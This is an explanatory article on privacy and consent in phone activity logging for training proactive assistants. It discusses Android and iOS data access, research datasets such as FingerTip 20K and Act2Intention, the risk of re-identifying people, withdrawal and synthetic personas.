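# Privacy and consent when phones log app use to train predictive assistants

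## What a phone can record about its use, and who can read it

A proactive assistant is software that predicts what its user wants and suggests or starts a task before being asked. Most phone assistants still wait for a command. A proactive one bases its predictions on records of past behavior. For example, a phone might offer to order a woman's usual soup as she leaves a clinic on a Thursday evening, because on earlier Thursdays it recorded a visit to the clinic and, an hour or so later, an order in a food-delivery app.

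An activity log is a time-stamped list of what a person does on a device, such as the apps she opens, the taps she makes or the screens she sees. The software that writes it is a logger, which can be an ordinary app or part of the operating system. Ordinary phones already have modest proactive features. For example, Android System Intelligence suggests the app a phone's owner may need next, according to Google's help page. Developers of more proactive assistants need more detailed logs from many people, and some write their own logger, such as the one written to collect the public dataset FingerTip 20K.

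### One evening in a log

These predictions use four kinds of data. App-use data consists of which app a person opened and when. A location category is the kind of place the person is in, such as home, office or clinic, rather than map coordinates. The time pattern includes the hour, the weekday and anything that repeats from week to week. A user profile contains stated facts about the person, such as age, sex, occupation and city, that the developer gives to the model.

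Here is an invented Thursday for the woman with the soup. Her user profile reads: female, 34, schoolteacher, Leeds.

| Time | Location category | App opened |
|---|---|---|
| 17:10 | school | job search |
| 18:04 | clinic | health insurance |
| 18:51 | pharmacy | payments |
| 19:30 | home | food delivery |
| 22:15 | home | messaging |
| 02:40 | home | job search |

No row contains a message, a search term or a diagnosis, but a stranger could still guess that she saw a doctor, got a prescription and is thinking of leaving her job, which she would probably not want her head teacher to know. The last row suggests a bad night. Eight Thursdays with the same clinic row would look like a course of treatment, though one evening proves little. The profile also makes her easier to identify, because far fewer people are 34-year-old women who teach in Leeds and visit a clinic on Thursdays than search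 for jobs at night.

The guesses can also be wrong. She may be driving her mother to the clinic and paying for her mother's medication, in which case the log describes the health of someone who never touched the phone. The mother is then a bystander, a person whose data appears in someone else's log. A more common bystander is the sender of a message captured in a screenshot.

Real logs support guesses of the same sort. Schmitt, Gieseler and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,571,252 app events in *Beyond Screen Time*, from 1,972 people who had installed one sec, an app that interrupts users as they open apps they find distracting. Grindr, a dating app for gay and bisexual men, ranked seventeenth by opening attempts among the worldwide users, and its name in a log hints at the owner's sexuality. An institution that assessed one of the underlying studies had decided it needed no formal ethics vote,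 judging the data neither sensitive nor suitable for identifying anyone. Schmitt and colleagues then matched unlabelled logs to the right person often enough to put that judgement in doubt.

### Events and totals

The weekly screen-time summary on many phones comes from the same raw data, but it adds up the minutes and discards the individual records. An event-level log keeps the time of every opening. The Danish part of the one sec data, from 243 adolescents aged 13 to 17, shows patterns that a daily total would lose. Their openings of social media apps peaked just before eight, when school starts, and dipped in step with 90-minute lessons. They peaked again at three on Fridays, when Danish schools hold a social hour.

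A study can also find more from individual events than from daily totals. When one sec began to interrupt these adolescents, their daily use fell from about 180 minutes to 132, which a total would have shown. The events also showed that the average session grew from 4.03 to 4.59 minutes, so the adolescents were making fewer and longer visits.

A proactive assistant depends mostly on timing. A monthly total of forty minutes in a food delivery app doesn't show whether to suggest ordering dinner at half past seven on a Thursday. The timed log entries that make this prediction possible also expose the clinic visits, so a developer cannot hide those visits by switching to totals without losing the feature. Schmitt and colleagues point out that an opening event in these logs shows only that an app came to the front of the screen, so posting, idle scrolling and opening the app by mistake all look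 the same.

### The routes on Android

An Android app ordinarily gets data on the use of other apps through a setting called usage access. According to Google's *UsageStatsManager* reference for developers, an app must declare the permission, and the phone's owner must then grant it in the Settings menu. Sony's *Apps*, a help page for its Android displays, explains that an app with this access can "track what other apps you're using and how often" and can also see the carrier and language settings.

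With that access, the app can request totals by day, week, month or year, or the events themselves. According to Google's *UsageEvents.Event* reference, each event contains the app's package name, usually the name of the screen inside the app, the type of event, and the time in milliseconds. The types cover an app moving to the foreground or background, the screen turning on or off, the lock screen appearing or going away, and the use of a shortcut. Events have no field for on-screen text or location.

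Android deletes these events after a few days, so a logger that wants a month of history has to fetch them regularly and save its own copy. Once it has done so, Android's deletion no longer protects the user. In July 2026 Google added a narrower option to a test version of Android (Google, *API Diff Specification*, 2026). It has its own permission and returns only the time spent in each app, for at most the past 30 days (Google, *AppUsageDurationQuery*). That is enough for a screen-time counter but would be of little use to a predictive assistant.

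A second route, the accessibility service, exposes much more. Google built it for software such as screen readers, which read aloud what is on the display for blind people. Once the owner turns a service on in the settings, it can follow clicks, read the open window's contents as a structured tree of elements, observe key presses before the rest of the system receives them, and take screenshots. Google's *AccessibilityService* reference lists one firm limit, which is that a screenshot fails if the window contains secure content.

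The same reference reserves the interface for helping people with disabilities, but Google's app store is less strict. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* does not count assistants and monitoring apps as accessibility tools, yet lets them use the interface if they explain their use of it and get the user's agreement. They may not use it to plan and carry out actions autonomously, though they may use it to follow fixed, human-written rules of the "if this, then that" kind. An assistant from the store may therefore use this interface to observe but not to act on its own plans, which rules out the more ambitious part of being "proactive". These rules don't apply to apps from outside the store, such as a research logger that participants install from a file.

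Screen capture is a separate mechanism, and the owner has to agree before each session, according to Google's *Media projection* guide. A session can cover the whole display or a single app's window. Single-window capture leaves out notifications, according to Google's *App screen sharing* guide, so it doesn't record a friend's message that appears as a notification during the session.

An app can also ask for a list of all the apps installed on the phone. The list doesn't show when they were used, but the presence of a diabetes app or a dating app can reveal a lot about the owner. Google's *Use of the broad package (App) visibility (QUERY_ALL_PACKAGES) permission* classes the list as personal and sensitive, and Google lets apps in its store see all of it only if their main function depends on that. Usage events contain no location, so a logger can record that someone was at a clinic only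 by asking them or by getting a location permission and matching the coordinates to a place. Google's *Manifest.permission* reference has separate entries for approximate location and background location.

Unlike these apps, Android System Intelligence is part of the operating system and has system permissions, so it can predict the next app without the owner first granting it access in Settings. It has no direct network access and connects to the cloud through a companion service, Private Compute Services. The two collect crash logs, diagnostics and device identifiers. The owner can turn off the analytics and clear the component's data, but only after the fact, and until then she relies on Google's engineering to protect her privacy.

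### Apple's tighter limits

Schmitt and colleagues note that iOS, the iPhone's operating system, by contrast does not let outside apps collect app use passively, and that an American study of adolescents recruited only Android owners for this reason. Apple's *Device Activity* framework does let an app set a schedule and receive a warning when the owner reaches a time limit.

An app can also show its user a chart of time spent in each app. The code that draws the chart runs in an isolated environment called a sandbox. According to Apple's *DeviceActivityReport* reference, this code can't make network requests or move sensitive content out of the sandbox, so the user sees the chart but the company behind the app never receives the figures. In *DeviceActivityReport* (2026), a thread on Apple's developer forum, the maker of a parental-control app reported that the sandboxed code correctly counted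 17 minutes across five apps, but the system blocked it from saving those figures where the rest of the app could read them. The app received only the child's total minutes, through time-limit warnings. Apple's representative replied that the restriction was deliberate, and an Apple engineer confirmed this in *Is Screen Time trapped inside DeviceActivityReport on purpose?*

With iOS 26.4, however, Apple introduced a special entitlement that it can grant to an app's maker, allowing the app to read usage data once the phone's owner approves. Developers posting in September 2026 under Apple's *Family Controls* forum tag report that it works, but with problems. The approval screen warns that only one app or service can hold the data at a time, and on one developer's test phones Apple's own Screen Time stopped showing new usage. Another developer found that the store version of an app never received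 the data. In another post, *iOS 26.4*, a developer complains that owners must now grant such an app everything or nothing, so they cannot let it block distracting apps while keeping their usage data private. These are developers' accounts, and they do not fit easily with the forum reply about deliberate restriction, which concerned phones already running iOS 26.4.1.

For the one sec data, each participant set up an iPhone automation for each monitored app, so that opening the app triggered one sec, which recorded the time. The worldwide users tracked 3.5 apps on average, so the logs cover only a few apps per person. Schmitt and colleagues consider the manual setup a strength, because people who build the logging themselves know what it covers.

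### Recording, keeping and training on the phone

The phrase "on-device logging" can blur the difference between where data is recorded and where it goes next. Almost all logging of app use happens on the phone, so the phrase doesn't tell users whether the data stays there. In the one sec study, for example, participants' phones recorded the data, and the researchers obtained millions of events.

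Usage records are better protected if they stay on the phone. Apple's sandbox keeps the data behind its usage charts there. Android also stores its usage events on the phone, but an app with usage access can copy them and, if it has a network connection, send them anywhere. A thief, a partner or malicious software that gets into the phone can read even a log that never leaves it.

Training on the phone lets a model learn from the log without sending the log's rows to a server. The usual method is federated learning, which Google lists among its techniques for Android System Intelligence. Each phone adjusts a copy of the model using its own data and sends the adjustments to a server, which merges them. Information derived from the log therefore leaves the phone, even though the log itself stays there.

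A company can also train a model on logs that volunteers uploaded, then run the finished model on everyone's phones. It could truthfully advertise on-device processing, meaning that the phone stores and analyses its owner's data without sending it to a server. The company would still have the volunteers' logs on its own computers.

### Notice, consent and the limits on use

Notice means telling people that someone is collecting their data, without needing their agreement. Consent is a free, informed and specific agreement that a person can refuse and later withdraw. A privacy policy gives notice. Google also requires store apps that use accessibility access but are not accessibility tools to give a separate explanation inside the app of what data they take and why, and to get a deliberate act from the user, such as tapping "accept". It is less clear whether that tap counts as consent in law.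 The usage-access switch is poorly suited to specific consent, because our schoolteacher cannot use it to share her food orders and withhold the insurance app.

Data minimisation means collecting no more personal data than the purpose requires. Google's *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information* (2026) applies this principle to location by barring apps from requesting a precise position when an approximate one is enough. The principle is harder to follow for predictive assistants, because developers can seldom tell in advance which log entries will help with prediction and are tempted to keep them all.

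Purpose limitation means that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. For example, an insurer should not set premiums using a log that was kept to time soup orders. Google's policy forbids apps in its store to sell such data and requires them to ask users again before using it for a new purpose.

Stanford Screenomics, a research platform for Android, has the most careful consent procedure among these examples. Stanford HAI's *What Your Phone Knows Could Help Scientists Understand Your Health* (2026) reports that it can collect more than 20 types of data, including screenshots and location. Participants must read about each type, how often the app collects it and what the researchers will do with it, then confirm that they understand. A conspicuous button lets them pause collection during a bank transfer or a private chat, for example. The other person in the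 chat cannot pause it and must rely on the participant to remember.

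## FingerTip 20K, a research logger and its public dataset

*FingerTip 20K* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing paid 95 Android users in mainland China to log everyday tasks on their own phones for a month. The logger recorded nothing until the user started it, whereas the Stanford Screenomics recorder keeps running unless a participant pauses it. The group wanted real examples for training two kinds of assistant: one that suggests a task before the user asks, and one that carries out a task the way that particular user would. They presented the work in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and have published the data for anyone to download.

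The dataset contains 21,437 episodes in 506 apps, or about 225 episodes per person. An episode is the record of one task from start to finish. An early version of the paper listed 91 participants, and some groups that reuse the data still give that figure.

### From a typed sentence to the server

The group recruited volunteers through crowdsourcing and had each fill in a questionnaire. The answers became a user profile with seven fields: user ID, sex, age, occupation, address, marital status and phone brand. In the example Yang and colleagues print, user 55 is a single 20-year-old male student with a Huawei phone, and his address is given only as "Beijing".

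Each volunteer then installed the logger, an app that uses Android's accessibility service. Suppose our schoolteacher had taken part. At half past seven she wants soup, so she opens the logger, types a request such as "order my usual soup for delivery" and picks a location category from a list of 12. She then places her order in the food-delivery app. For every action, the logger saves a screenshot, the type of action, where on the screen she made it, and the accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons and text on display. It uploads this to the group's cloud server with her request, the time and the location category.

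The order took up one row in the invented log of her Thursday. The average FingerTip episode has 11 steps, so the group would receive about 11 screenshots, which could show the restaurant, the dish, the price and her delivery address.

Yang and colleagues used location categories to avoid revealing where people were. The 12 choices are residence, office, school, dining place, shopping mall, medical institution, entertainment venue, sports venue, cultural venue, transportation, urban street and natural outdoor space. Volunteers could type a new category if none of these fit. The categories are a sensible protection, but a screenshot of a map or a delivery form can still reveal where someone is.

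Some Chinese apps support the accessibility service poorly, which left gaps in the record of taps. To fill them, the group used Qwen-VL-Max, a proprietary model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to infer what the user had done from screenshots taken before and after an action. The group also tested commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on the volunteers' profiles and past intentions. Companies outside the university therefore probably processed some of the data.

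### The prediction task

Yang and colleagues write the suggestion problem as a function:

I = f(U, T, S, I_history, O)

Here f is the model under test and I is its output, a single sentence that names the app the user wants and what she wants to do with it. U is the user profile. T is the current time, accurate to the second. S, for "scenario", is the location category. I_history lists up to 20 of the user's recent intentions, with the time and location category of each. O contains up to the first three screenshots of the user's current activity. If the screenshots already show the restaurant's page, the model has little left to predict, so O is empty in the main test.

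For the schoolteacher, the model would receive her profile, a Thursday at 19:30, "residence" and the last 20 sentences she typed. It should answer that she wants to order soup in her food-delivery app. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, then judges whether this answer expresses the same intention as the sentence she actually typed. The success rate is the share of episodes that it judges to match. The group also scored how similar the two sentences were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

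The test never requires the model to decide whether to make a suggestion at all, because every episode begins with a person who wanted something. A real assistant faces that decision all day. *PersonalAlign* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added it in a new benchmark, AndroidIntent, built from the same volunteers' records. The benchmark includes 100 moments when no suggestion was wanted. GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, still made a suggestion in 62% of them, and most of the other models did so in more than 90%.

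### What the data bought

Without extra training, the best model, GPT-4.1, got 7.2% of its suggestions right, and Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a small open model with seven billion parameters, got 3.1%. Fine-tuning the small model, or training it further on examples of the task, raised its success rate to as much as 26.0%. Human annotators who attempted 400 of the test episodes got 30.3% right.

The gap between the fine-tuned model's 26.0% and the annotators' 30.3% may be smaller than it looks, because both figures come from samples. The standard error, or typical size of the chance error, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a success rate p measured on n episodes. It is 2.3 percentage points for the annotators and 1.4 for the model, if the model was tested on the full set of 1,000 episodes. The standard error of the difference is then about 2.7 points, while the difference itself is 4.3. The abstract of *FingerTip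 20K* describes a "huge gap" between people and existing agents, which is fair for GPT-4.1 but hardly for the fine-tuned model. Even so, an assistant with the fine-tuned model's success rate would be wrong about three times in four.

More training data helped, with diminishing returns. The small model's suggestions were correct 9.7% of the time after fine-tuning on 1,000 episodes and 19.9% after fine-tuning on 14,706 with the same method.

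Some of the gain may come from the model having learned about these particular people, because the group trained it on the earlier part of each volunteer's month and tested it on the last part. To test it on strangers, the group removed three volunteers from the training data, and the model then got 15.1% of their episodes right. There were only 126 of those episodes, so the standard error is about 3 points and the shortfall from 19.9% could be chance. Either way, most of the benefit carried over to people whose logs the model had never seen, so training only on paid volunteers looks workable for a commercial assistant.

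### Which inputs the predictions needed

Yang and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one input at a time to see how much worse the results get. They used GPT-4.1 and no screenshots. The last column below is an estimate that assumes they used all 1,000 test episodes in each run.

| What GPT-4.1 received | Success rate | Drop (points) | Standard error of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
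| Everything | 7.2% | – | – |
| No user profile | 6.5% | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| No location category | 6.1% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| No time | 4.1% | 3.1 | 1.0 |

A success rate near 7% on 1,000 episodes has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of √(0.8² + 0.8²), or about 1.1 points. A drop smaller than twice that could easily be due to chance. Removing the profile reduced the number of correct answers by seven out of 1,000, which is too few to distinguish from noise. Removing the time reduced it by 31, or about three standard errors.

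If the model answered the same episodes with and without the profile, comparing its answers one by one would be a more sensitive test, but the paper reports only totals. The episodes also come in clusters from the same 95 people, so the true error is somewhat larger than estimated. The similarity scores fell slightly without the profile too, from 0.35 to 0.32, so the profile may help a little. Confirming a drop as small as 0.7 points would take roughly 10,000 test episodes for each version.

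The profile may add so little because a model can guess much of it from the person's last 20 intentions. If one of them is "find tomorrow's lecture room", for example, a field that says "student" adds little. Deleting the field therefore does only so much for privacy, since anyone who reads the intentions can make the same guess.

The profile makes a person much easier to identify, and there is no good evidence here that it improves suggestions. Data minimisation is therefore still a fairly clear reason for developers to leave it out until a larger test shows a benefit. The ablation covers only one 2025 model without fine-tuning, and a stronger model might make better use of the same facts, but a developer who wants to collect them should have to show that they help.

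Time is harder to leave out, though an assistant may not need it to the second. Yang and colleagues removed it completely and did not test rounding it. Lyu and colleagues built a system that finds people's routines by comparing the hour at which they did similar things, and it made better suggestions than GPT-5.1 did with only the recent records. Storing "Thursday, 19:00 to 20:00" instead of 19:30:42 might therefore make suggestions only slightly worse.

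The location category is harder to judge. Removing it in the ablation caused a drop of about one standard error, but location may matter more for deciding when not to make a suggestion. Lyu and colleagues built a system that looks for habits that recur at a steady hour and in the same kind of place, and it cut unwanted suggestions from 62% to 49%. Without the check for steady times and places, the figure rose to nearly 70%. The test included only 100 moments when the system should have stayed quiet, so the improvement from 62% to 49% is uncertain.

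Screenshots are the most revealing part of the log, but they helped suggestions less than the typed intentions did. GPT-4.1's success rate was 4.3% with three screenshots and no history, 7.2% with 20 past intentions and no screenshots, and 9.9% with both. Without screenshots, the rate rose from 7.2% to 9.6% when DeepSeek-V3 summarised the most relevant intentions from the person's whole history, which is an argument for keeping typed intentions for longer.

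Taps and accessibility trees do not appear in the formula. The group collected them for the assistant that carries out tasks, where the benefit was mixed. After fine-tuning on 1,000 episodes, the small model completed 12.5% of its tasks, up from 1.5%, while UI-TARS, a model built to operate screens, completed 38.5% without this training. Volunteers rated the fine-tuned model's way of working as closer to their own habits, at 3.35 out of 5 against 2.72 for UI-TARS. Training on one of the two jobs did not improve performance on the other, so these results give a developer who only wants to make suggestions no reason to record what people tap.

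### Consent and screening

The group told volunteers how it expected to use their data before they signed a data usage agreement, and they kept the right to delete their data. The group says it paid them in line with living-wage laws. The best safeguard was that volunteers had to start each recording themselves. Our schoolteacher could therefore log her soup order and nothing else, which Android's usage-access switch does not allow. She would, however, have to trust that the logger had stopped when it indicated that it had, because an accessibility service can keep reading the screen for as long as she leaves it on.

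The group asked volunteers not to upload private information, which left each of them to decide what was private as they used their phones. During training, the group also encouraged volunteers to avoid vague or overly simple descriptions, because clear ones make better data. These two instructions could conflict. "Order my usual soup from the place near the clinic" is a better training example than "order food", but it also reveals more about the volunteer.

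The group then screened the uploads in two rounds. In one, an AI model checked only the first and last screenshots of each episode. An average episode has 11 screenshots, so the model skipped about nine, including any in the middle that showed a list of chats or an address form. Only the other round could catch private information in the skipped screenshots.

Yang and colleagues published their volunteers' screenshots. They assume that screenshots can be shared after anonymisation, but concede that records of this kind "can still contain unique visual features that allow re-identification", which means linking a record stripped of names back to the person it describes. They recommend looking into selective redaction, which blanks out the identifying parts of a screen, or artificial replays of the recorded tasks, before anyone deploys such a system widely.

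An outside analysis suggests that they still contain a good deal of personal material. Park, Shim and Gong (2026), in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, examined 103,199 steps by 83 of the volunteers and grouped them into 60,383 stretches of activity on the same screen. In 51,761 of these, or 86%, at least one text label appeared for only one user of that app. They counted numbers and times as labels, so many of the single-user labels will be trivial, such as a price or a clock reading. But one of the screens they print shows the name of a shop in somebody's order, and another shows an unread group chat. The other members of that chat are bystanders who had not signed the volunteer's agreement.

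Redaction would also make the data less useful to researchers. In the same analysis, software agents that operate a phone had a success rate 4.88 percentage points lower, on average, on screens with such labels. Park and colleagues caution that the screens also differed in other ways, such as the app and the task. If personal clutter does confuse these agents, a dataset with the clutter blanked out would hide the problem. Park and colleagues instead generated the clutter, filling ten apps with chats, transactions and saved posts to match ten test profiles, and ran the same tasks for each profile. This produces realistic clutter without exposing anyone's real messages, though how realistic it is depends on the generator.

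### Finding one person among 95

The public files make it easy to follow one person through the month. Each volunteer has a folder named with their user ID, which holds a folder for each episode, named with the date and time to the second. An episode contains the screenshots, accessibility trees, actions, typed intention, user ID, time, location category and app. It doesn't include the volunteer's profile, but Yang and colleagues note that the user ID can be used to look it up.

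A volunteer's profile alone may be enough to single them out. Of the 95 volunteers, 41 are women and about a third have jobs. If women are as likely as men to be employed, about 14 of the volunteers are employed women. If those 14 live in ten different cities, knowing the city as well would usually leave one or two people, and knowing the age would usually leave only one, even without marital status or phone brand.

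Singling out a row in this way doesn't reveal the person's name. Beijing has many single male students aged 20 with Huawei phones, and user 55's profile doesn't show which one he is. But a colleague who knows that a woman took part in the study, and knows her age, job and city, could probably find her folder and read roughly 225 of her intentions, with screenshots. Someone without that knowledge could look for a name or an address in the screenshots.

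The timestamps could also identify a user. A delivery company records every order with the customer's name. If a folder shows five orders through its app in a month, each timed to the second, the company could search for the one account with orders at those times. That would take no special skill. Rounding the times to the hour would make it much harder, though with enough orders the pattern might still be unique. Even in much larger groups, a few facts about app use are often enough to identify someone.

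Yang and colleagues compared how volunteers carried out similar tasks and found that the sequences of taps differed clearly more between age groups than within them. The way a volunteer gets to a checkout page may therefore hint at her age even if the group deletes her profile.

### Withdrawal after publication

If a volunteer changes her mind a year later, the group can easily find her data, which is in a folder labeled with her number, and remove it from the public download. But the group can't recall copies that other people have already made.

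Several research groups have built new datasets from those copies. Lyu and colleagues made AndroidIntent from the records of 91 volunteers. *Relevance Does Not Imply Applicability* (2026) reports tests on AndroidIntent, with long-term records from 82 users, so at least three groups have now handled some of the volunteers' data. *Me-Agent* (2026) includes another benchmark, which covers 60 users and 33 apps. For a volunteer's withdrawal to take full effect, each of these groups would have to learn of it, find her records and delete them, which is possible only if they kept the original user numbers.

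In their ethics statement, Lyu and colleagues note that the original participants signed an agreement and were told not to upload anything sensitive. That is a reasonable defence of the reuse, because building a better phone assistant is close to the purpose the volunteers accepted. But it does not give volunteers who withdraw from the original study a way to tell Lyu and colleagues.

Deleting a volunteer's folder does not remove her data from a model already trained on it. The straightforward remedy is to retrain the model without her data. Yang and colleagues tested a larger removal when they took three volunteers, seven apps and four types of intention out of the training set, which eliminated 1,294 of 16,000 episodes. The retrained model scored 19.9% on the original test, against 20.3% with all the data, a difference well within chance. One person's withdrawal would remove far fewer episodes,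 so the developer could not plausibly object that the assistant would get worse. Retraining would take computing time, but only a modest amount for a small model.

Researchers may be more reluctant to change the test set, because they want to compare new models with old results. Here too the effect is small, since one volunteer accounts for about ten of the 1,000 suggestion episodes and removing her could move a score by about one point at most. That could change a close ranking, but the groups could rerun the leading models.

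The group could have made withdrawal work better by giving the data only to researchers who registered and promised to delete a volunteer's records on request. It could also have set a date for making the files public. Volunteers would have needed to know before signing that they could withdraw completely until that date, but afterwards could only stop further distribution.

The FingerTip volunteers at least know which university to contact. *Act2Intention* (2026) uses logs that a phone manufacturer collected and passed on, and its researchers did not know how participants could withdraw.

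## Act2Intention, logs passed on by a phone maker

*Act2Intention*, by researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University and Tsinghua University in China, uses phone logs from 90 people. A company the researchers identify only as a major smartphone manufacturer recruited the participants, recorded their phone use between March 1 and April 29, 2024, and passed on the processed logs. The researchers used these to make a benchmark, a set of data and tests for comparing AI models, and published it for anyone to download in September 2026.

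### What the phone maker recorded

A participant switched on the company's recorder and then used her phone as usual. Each time she changed apps, a dialog box prompted her to state what she was using the app for. The recorder also took screenshots and logged her actions across apps until she stopped it. Each entry contains the time, the foreground app, what was on the screen, the type of action (a tap, long press, swipe, key press or typing), the action's details, and the intention she had stated.

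Those details include the text she typed, which Android's usage events leave out. A search term or a message to a friend can reveal far more than the app's name.

FingerTip's volunteers started their logger for each task, but our schoolteacher would have had to remember to stop this recorder before opening her insurance app. The dialog boxes would at least have reminded her that it was running.

The participants supplied 13,149 intentions and 134,542 actions. That is about 146 intentions each over 60 days, or two or three a day, so the logs probably cover only a small part of their phone use.

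### What the company kept back

The company did not tell the researchers the participants' age, sex or technical background, citing confidentiality agreements and privacy policies. It also did not disclose how it had recruited participants, how they could withdraw or what it had paid them.

Act2Intention nevertheless reports that the company collected the logs with "explicit user consent". The paper gives some support for this. The company warned participants of privacy risks and told them that the study aimed to infer their intentions, and the research kept to that purpose. The paper does not report whether participants knew that universities would receive their logs or that anyone could later download them.

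Consent must also be freely given. An employee whose manager asks for volunteers may feel unable to refuse, unlike a stranger who answers an advertisement. The researchers do not know whether participants were recruited in either of these ways, and they could not tell a participant who changed her mind how to withdraw. On these points, their statement about consent repeats the company's assurance, which they could not check.

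None of this is evidence that the company treated anyone badly. Its ethics board approved the collection, though a university board would have been more independent. The company anonymised the logs, screened them, and removed private details from the stated intentions before sharing anything. Act2Intention states that no private information remains, but it reports no test of the filters.

Withholding participants' age and sex also made them harder to single out than the people profiled in FingerTip. But disclosing how the company recruited participants, how much it paid them and how they could withdraw would not have identified anyone. A university could refuse to accept logs without this information.

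Anonymisation can make withdrawal harder. If the company destroyed the list linking names to user numbers, nobody can find a participant's records to delete them, but if it kept the list, it can still identify everyone. One way to avoid both problems is to give each participant a random code, store it with her records and keep no list. She could then ask anyone who holds the data to delete her records by sending the code, without giving her name.

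### A profile written from the log

The researchers used DeepSeek-R1, a language model, to write a persona, or description, of each participant from the times, apps and stated intentions in her log. They told it to merge similar habits, mention any that recur at particular times, and keep to what the log supports without speculating. They warned that too much merging would produce a description that fits most people and fails to reflect "the individual's unique traits".

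The request for unique traits makes sense for prediction, but it works against privacy because a description that fits few people helps to single someone out. One persona in the paper is a sociable person who checks the weather in several cities with MyObservatory, the Hong Kong Observatory's app, and shops on Etsy. This may not describe a real participant, but it shows how a persona can suggest where someone lives, even though the company had withheld region and other demographics. Even just a list of apps can suggest a person's sex or income.

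Another persona, which the researchers use as sample input for generating data, describes a 29-year-old woman who works in technology, owns a small dog, holds progressive views and has no particular religion. She is probably invented, but a later user of the logs could ask a model for the same kinds of details, and nothing the company withheld would prevent that.

The personas improved predictions only a little. A fine-tuned DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters named the right category for the next intention 55.5% of the time with a persona and 53.1% without one. All five models tested improved on this measure, but their descriptions of the intention itself barely changed. Act2Intention does not mention excluding the test period from the logs that DeepSeek-R1 used to write the personas. If those logs included it, the personas contained hints of the answers and the true gain is smaller.

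### Records invented from a real persona

Only 18% of the 72,511 intentions in the benchmark come from real logs. A model wrote the others by role-playing a user with a given persona, and the screen-operating model UI-TARS then carried out each invented task on a simulated phone. Ten students rated 30 real and 30 simulated samples for realism without knowing which were real.

| Persona | Activity | Personas | Intentions | Realism (out of 5) |
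|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a participant's log | Real | 90 | 13,149 | 4.19 |
| From a participant's log | Invented | the same 90 | 17,678 | 3.91 |
| Invented | Invented | 270 | 41,684 | 3.55 |

If the schoolteacher's persona mentioned job searches at night and a clinic on Thursdays, the generator might invent a Thursday in May on which she books an appointment and updates her CV. She did neither that day, but a colleague who recognised her from the persona would still learn that she wants to leave her job, and might also believe the invented events.

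The researchers' quality check requires this resemblance. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a new persona from each invented sequence, and the researchers discarded the sequence if the new persona differed too much from the original. Any sequence that passed still carries much of the original description. Invented records based on a participant's persona should therefore count as data about her, and a request to delete her log should cover the persona and everything generated from it.

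The case is weaker for the 270 invented personas. The researchers derived them from the real ones but do not report checking whether any was a near copy. If none was, deleting one participant's data need not affect the invented personas.

The same link may have weakened one of the benchmark's tests. To see how well models predict for strangers, the researchers set aside data from ten participants. A fine-tuned Llama model predicted the right category for 43.6% of these participants' next intentions, against 37.5% without fine-tuning. For participants whose earlier logs were in the training data, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 37.8% to 54.2%, so the gain for the ten was only about a third as large. But the researchers do not mention removing the invented records based on the ten participants' personas from the training data. If those records stayed in, the model had already learned something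 about the ten, and its accuracy for real strangers could be lower than 43.6%.

### A recorder for computers

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected its own logs, from computers rather than phones. Its recorder, LifeTrace, took a screenshot every second and logged the application and window title. Over a month, the participants, mostly students, contributed more than 500 hours of recorded work.

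Tang and colleagues told participants what data they would collect, how they would protect it, and that they might publish the research. Participants could pause or leave at any time, and the group promised to delete the data of anyone who left within seven days. The recorder skipped sensitive programs, such as banking ones. A model then checked the images for names, passwords and similar details. Participants could then keep, blur or delete each remaining image without giving a reason.

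This is a better consent procedure than anything the phone maker disclosed, but the review may have been less thorough than it sounds. At one screenshot a second, 500 hours of recording produce 1.8 million images, and looking at each for one second would take another 500 hours. Removing exact duplicates and high-risk images would have shortened the review by an unknown amount. The screening model was Qwen3-VL-Plus, which Alibaba hosts, so an outside company probably received screenshots before the participants had a chance to delete them.

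About a quarter of the 28,528 recorded events involve an AI chatbot, and the group used a model to extract the full conversations. People may tell a chatbot things they would not tell a friend. The group gives raw screenshots only to approved researchers who sign an agreement, and its licence bans commercial use and attempts to identify anyone. This arrangement makes later deletions easier to enforce than FingerTip's public release does, but bystanders still have no say.

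### Logs taken from the phone network

A mobile network can log app use without any software on the phone. *Smartphone App Usage Prediction Using Points of Interest* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2017) used a week of records from more than 6 million devices in Shanghai. The records came from deep packet inspection, in which a network operator examines the traffic passing through its equipment to work out which app sent it. If our schoolteacher had lived there, the operator could have logged her use of the insurance app through the mast near the clinic, and no setting on her phone would have shown or stopped this. Yong Li of Tsinghua co-authored that study and also worked on *Act2Intention*.

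Tsinghua University's web page for a smaller released dataset, *App Usage Behavior Modeling and Prediction*, lists the 2017 paper as the one to cite. According to IEEE DataPort's page of the same title, the dataset covers 1,000 users and gives the time, base station, app and amount of data for each record. The Tsinghua page includes a contact address, but phone customers who don't know they are in the data have no reason to write to it.

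In *LLMApp*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the next app a person would use, with records of 870 people in Shanghai that an internet provider collected during one week of April 2016. The city, length and type of record suggest that this is the same collection as the released one, though the counts of apps and locations differ. Liu and colleagues also used records of 9,466 people from an operator in Nanchang.

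Liu and colleagues write that both collections had "proper authorization from users and data providers", but they do not describe what the users authorised or how. An operator is unlikely to have obtained specific, informed agreement from millions of customers for one research project. More likely, customers accepted a general clause in their phone contracts, which is closer to notice than to consent.

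Their protections are better documented. They replaced user identities with numbers, used coarse regions instead of coordinates, rounded times to the hour and limited the data to academic research. In Shanghai, where the people in the data used 305 apps, the model's first guess at the next app was still right 63.8% of the time, or 56.8% without a record of the person's longer-term habits. Both figures are far above FingerTip's, but predicting which app someone will open is much easier than predicting what they want to do in it.

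### Can simulated users replace logs?

If a model could invent realistic users from scratch, nobody would have to hand over a log. Kong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ProactiveMobile*, tried something close to this at Xiaomi, another phone maker. Language models wrote the user profiles, phone states and tasks a user might want next, although many of the underlying screen recordings were real. Thirty people spent four months checking the results, at a cost of $210,000. The best fine-tuned model matched an accepted answer 19.15% of the time. Because models had proposed the answers, this score partly measures how well one model predicts other models' suggestions, rather than what people want.

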